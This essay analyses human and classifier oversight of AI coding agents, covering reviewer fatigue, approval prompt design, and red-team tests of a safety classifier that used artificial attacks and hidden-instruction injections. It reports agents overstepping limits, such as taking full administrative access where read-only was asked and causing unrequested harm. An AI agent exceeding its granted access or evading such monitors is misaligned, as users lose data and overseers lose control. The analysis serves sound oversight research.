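Letting an agent take low-risk actions without asking leaves the reviewer fresher for the rest. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (June 2026) models this trade-off. Its author listed 125 actions that a coding agent might take and judged that 83 needed a person's approval or should never run. Fixed rules and an AI model gave every action a risk score. The system sends actions above a chosen score to a reviewer and runs the others automatically.

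The reviewer catches every danger among the first C requests. After that, their reliability falls by two percentage points per request until it reaches 20%. If ℓ is the number of requests so far, reliability is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

A reviewer with a capacity C of 25 is therefore down to 50% by the 50th request and 20% by the 65th. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that get through, either because the system never sent them to the reviewer or because the reviewer approved them.

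| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangers that get through at that share | Dangers that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 who sees all 125 actions lets through about 47 of the 83 dangerous ones. If the system sends the reviewer only the 80 riskiest actions, about 35 dangerous ones get through, including some the reviewer never sees.

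A smaller calculation shows why. Suppose the reviewer's reliability has fallen to 60%, and ten more requests are waiting, five of them dangerous. Adding one request ahead of them lowers the reviewer's reliability on each by two points, so the reviewer will catch 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 fewer dangerous requests on average. If the extra request has a probability q of being dangerous, reviewing it catches 0.6q. It is worth sending only if 0.6q > 0.1, so q has to be above 17%, a third of the average risk of the ten requests behind it. If dangerous requests were a hundred times rarer, the threshold would also be a hundred times lower, still a third of the average.

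This result comes from a model, not a study of people. The paper acknowledges that the benefit of sending fewer requests follows from the fatigue curve it assumes, and nobody has fitted that curve to real reviewers. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer never errs, whereas the testers in Anthropic's trial missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. The labels are one person's judgement, and when an AI model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, they agreed only moderately on which actions were dangerous. The shares of 64% and 72% therefore don't show how many requests a real team should see, though the argument that extra requests use up attention is sounder.

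The paper also shows the problem with ignoring fatigue. With fatigue left out and a missed catastrophe treated as 50 times as bad as a needless request, the optimal policy was to send the reviewer almost everything.

### Approving plans and batches

Reviewers can also make fewer decisions if each one covers more work. A developer who answers 200 prompts a day at five seconds each spends about 17 minutes on them. If the developer instead approves one plan for each of the day's ten tasks, the same 17 minutes allow 100 seconds per plan. Claude Code users already reject far more plans than single commands, though not always because they see a danger.

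A plan describes only what the agent intends to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do. An agent that departs from an approved plan may then get less scrutiny than one that had no plan. The paper also suggests batch review, in which the agent finishes a coherent piece of work and shows all the changes at once. That would expose departures from the plan, but only after they have happened. Batch review therefore suits code that a developer can restore, but actions such as payments and permanent deletions still need their own approval prompts.

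### Prompts that state consequences

Some dangerous requests look harmless when viewed alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks permission to send it. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the prompt reveals the problem. The paper proposes a prompt that quotes the user's original restriction and adds that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. The user then decides whether that breaks the restriction.

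The paper tested four screens on 80 volunteers. Half of the requests broke the user's restrictions. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the pooled refusal rates, so they are approximate.

| Screen | Refused forbidden requests | Refused legitimate requests | Median time | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 1.26 | 0.75 |
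| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Details, restriction and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 1.77 | 0.19 |

Improved screens seem to have made reviewers better at telling forbidden requests from permitted ones, and also more willing to refuse. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Arranging the same facts by consequence cut approvals of forbidden requests by another 8 points after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. This arrangement did not help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, reviewers approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with each of the two fullest screens.

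The fuller consequence screen also took 17 seconds longer per decision than the short description, which adds up to almost an hour for someone with 200 requests a day. Such a screen is realistic only for a reviewer who sees few requests, so it can only complement a shorter queue.

Reviewers could also over-trust consequence statements. The volunteers saw only correct ones. In the paper's tests, the software that would have to produce the statements detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported too little evidence on six. Nobody knows how often reviewers would notice a wrong or missing statement, but an experiment on AI explanations, described by the EDPS, gives some cause for concern. The 220 clinicians in the experiment chose antidepressants with the help of an AI, and chose significantly worse when it gave them a wrong recommendation with a simple, easily understood explanation.

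### Judging first

Overseers who record their own judgement before seeing the machine's can compare the two. According to the EDPS, some hospitals using AI-assisted radiology encourage clinicians to read the image before they see the system's recommendation, which can reduce automation bias. The same procedure might help with loss aversion. If a recommendation to continue becomes the reference point, an overseer who has already written down "25% chance of a fault, stop above 20%" may notice that they are now demanding more evidence before stopping.

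Judging first does not fully solve the problem. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers did so and still became more confident in the AI's wrong answers, though they might have done worse without that step. Users may also resent the extra work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* mentions early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI.

Judging first suits a release committee better than a developer facing a permission prompt, because the developer has no decision to make until the agent proposes something. The nearest equivalent for the developer is to write rules in advance about what the agent may do. But in Yan's experiment, people who did this blocked fewer overreaching actions than those who answered each request as it came.

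A second reviewer can also supply an independent judgement. The EDPS recommends that the two decide separately if speed matters and the first opinion might sway the second. If each independently refuses 13.6% of dangerous commands, and either can block a command, together they refuse 25%. They also refuse 6% of harmless commands, up from 3% for one reviewer. The majority vote that failed with the blood cell images instead required several people to spot the same cancer. The gain shrinks if both reviewers are tired or both trust the machine for the same reason.

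### Planted errors with feedback

Planted errors can train reviewers as well as test them. In airport security, X-ray screening software inserts fictional threats into images of real bags at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they caught each one. The EDPS recommends this approach for AI oversight, saying it keeps people attentive, but gives no figure for how much it improves detection.

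Feedback may raise reviewers' sensitivity by teaching them what a danger looks like. It may also stop them from concluding, after a long run of harmless prompts, that dangers hardly ever occur. If a reviewer starts out expecting one dangerous prompt in 50, planting them at about that rate would keep the estimate roughly where it began. If real dangers are much rarer than that, the reviewer will refuse too many harmless requests by the standards of the stopping rule, so a company has to decide how many such refusals it will accept.

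*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests that a reviewer who misses a planted error should get a break, a change of task or retraining. It also warns that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people start working to any measure managers judge them by. A reviewer scored only on missed errors can get a perfect score by refusing everything, so the score should also count needless refusals.

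### The case for a classifier

All of these redesigns keep a person in charge of each decision. In August 2026, Anthropic argued that a classifier should make these decisions instead for most users of its coding agent. Its argument has five premises, the last mostly implicit.

| Premise | Anthropic's evidence | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| People who answer prompts miss most dangerous commands | The trial with 1,053 testers | The testers had no project to lose, and better prompts might have helped them |
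| The classifier catches more | It blocked 89% of the same commands | It may share the agent's own errors |
| Real work goes better with the classifier | Unrequested serious harm in 2.4% of flagged sessions, against 6.3% with manual approval | The sample is selected and a model graded it |
| The company can find and repair the classifier's weaknesses | An outside test in which its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% | The attacks were artificial, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result |
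| People lose little by giving up the prompts | They approve 97% of them anyway | Their skill and their knowledge of the work may decline |

If all five hold, the classifier is the better default for a typical user. This is true even if the classifier isn't good in absolute terms, as long as it's better than the reviewing people actually do.

The figures for real work come only from flagged sessions, in accounts whose owners allowed the company to analyse their data. The classifier did better among these at every level of severity, but the rates among all sessions depend on how often each kind is flagged. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 classifier sessions, serious unrequested harm would occur in 63 manual sessions and 72 classifier sessions. The classifier's overall rate of serious harm is higher whenever its sessions are flagged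 more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic has not published the flagging rates. Classifier sessions probably run longer, which gives them more chances to be flagged. They also get more work done, so a comparison by session is unfair to the classifier.

The grading is a smaller worry. If the model that graded the sessions makes similar errors to the classifier, it could miss the harms the classifier let through. For this to explain the whole gap, the grading model would have to miss about 62% of the serious harm in classifier sessions and none in manual ones. That seems unlikely, and people could check it by grading a few hundred sessions without knowing which kind each one was.

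### How good the classifier is

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran the red-team test, in which outsiders look for a system's weaknesses. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo retested the classifier, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. On these, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

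The improvement on unseen attacks is the most reassuring result, because it can't be due to memorising the examples. The fall from 12% to 7% combines shared and unseen attacks, so it probably overstates the classifier's improvement a little. Anthropic cautions against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use. The attacks were meant to be harder to catch than anything its agent would do unprompted, but an ordinary mistake might be harder to recognise than a deliberate attack.

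In a second outside test, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to mislead agents through instructions hidden in the material they read. None succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with the classifier on, but only 0.09% succeeded with all checks off, so the classifier had almost no room to improve the result.

Anthropic gains from the change. Its customers can leave agents running for hours, and it reports that business users who adopted the classifier submit about 25% more pull requests. This commercial interest can influence which comparisons the company runs and publishes, though it doesn't make the figures wrong, and an agent that destroyed customers' data would also hurt its business. Apollo and Trajectory Labs were working with Anthropic or at its request, so their work can't replace a test that Anthropic didn't arrange.

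The concern that the agent and the classifier share errors is harder to dismiss. An agent may delete a folder because it has misread the user's request, and a classifier with similar training may misread the request in the same way. The commands in the trial of testers can't show whether this happens, because someone wrote them for the trial. The 52 real cases from Anthropic's staff sessions are a better guide, and the classifier missed 17% of those, compared with 11% in the trial. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, so the difference is at most a hint of shared errors. Anthropic also describes an agent that had to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier caught the mismatch, so the two models don't always make the same mistake. An outside group could measure the overlap by running another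 developer's classifier on the same actions and counting how many both miss.

Some facts are not available to either model. The user may be the only one who knows that nobody else has a copy of a file, or that a customer is giving a demonstration from the live database this afternoon.

### Oversight and the loss of skill

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* takes nearly the opposite position. It argues that people oversee agents badly because of how companies build and deploy the agents, and that developers should give the overseer's needs the same priority as the agent's abilities. On this view, Anthropic's trial compares a classifier with people using a poor tool. No published trial has compared the classifier with people who see a few well-designed requests. The volunteers with the consequence screen refused 76% of forbidden requests, but half of their requests were forbidden, so that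 rate is weak evidence of how well a developer would do when only one request in a thousand is dangerous.

The paper's main concern is Bainbridge's irony of automation, that overseeing a system erodes the skills needed to oversee it. Newcomers may never learn a task well enough to recognise a mistake. Companies may make this worse if they train agents on users' approvals, because tired users approve confident plans that are easy to skim, and training then produces more such plans. The paper answers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise a series of actions as it goes.

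The evidence for lasting harm is early and comes largely from self-reports, studies of other kinds of automation and a small body of work on generative AI, including one study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The argument also counts less against the classifier than it first appears to. Clicking "approve" on 97% of prompts can't be maintaining anyone's skills, so removing the prompts takes away little practice. The paper's remedy for lost skill is regular work without AI, which a company could require with or without a classifier.

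The user's skill matters more when the classifier has blocked so many actions that Claude Code goes back to asking the user. By then the user may have been away for an hour, and the request is likely to be one of the hardest of the day. Before deciding, they need a short account of what the agent was trying to do and why the classifier stopped it. The EDPS says more generally that an overseer who suddenly takes over needs time and information to react.

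The two positions overlap in practice. The paper also recommends limits on what an agent may do alone and automatic checks alongside human review, and Anthropic still wants people to review high-stakes changes themselves. The two differ over whether a person or a classifier should decide ordinary cases. For those, the evidence favours the classifier over current prompts. The evidence doesn't cover decisions about releasing or withdrawing a model, which are too rare and varied for anyone to have tested a classifier on them.

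Anthropic's advice on high-stakes changes is sound only if people review those changes differently from ordinary prompts. Suppose one such change in 1,000 is dangerous, the classifier misses 11% of dangerous changes, and each check takes an effort of 0.01 on the scale used earlier. A careful reviewer who catches half of the dangerous changes the classifier misses is worth the effort if each would do harm of more than about 180 on the same scale. If the reviewer catches only 5% of them, as the testers did, the harm must be more than about 1,800. A company that follows the advice should therefore keep these requests separate from the prompts that developers click through, and send them to someone who sees few other requests and knows the system well enough to object.
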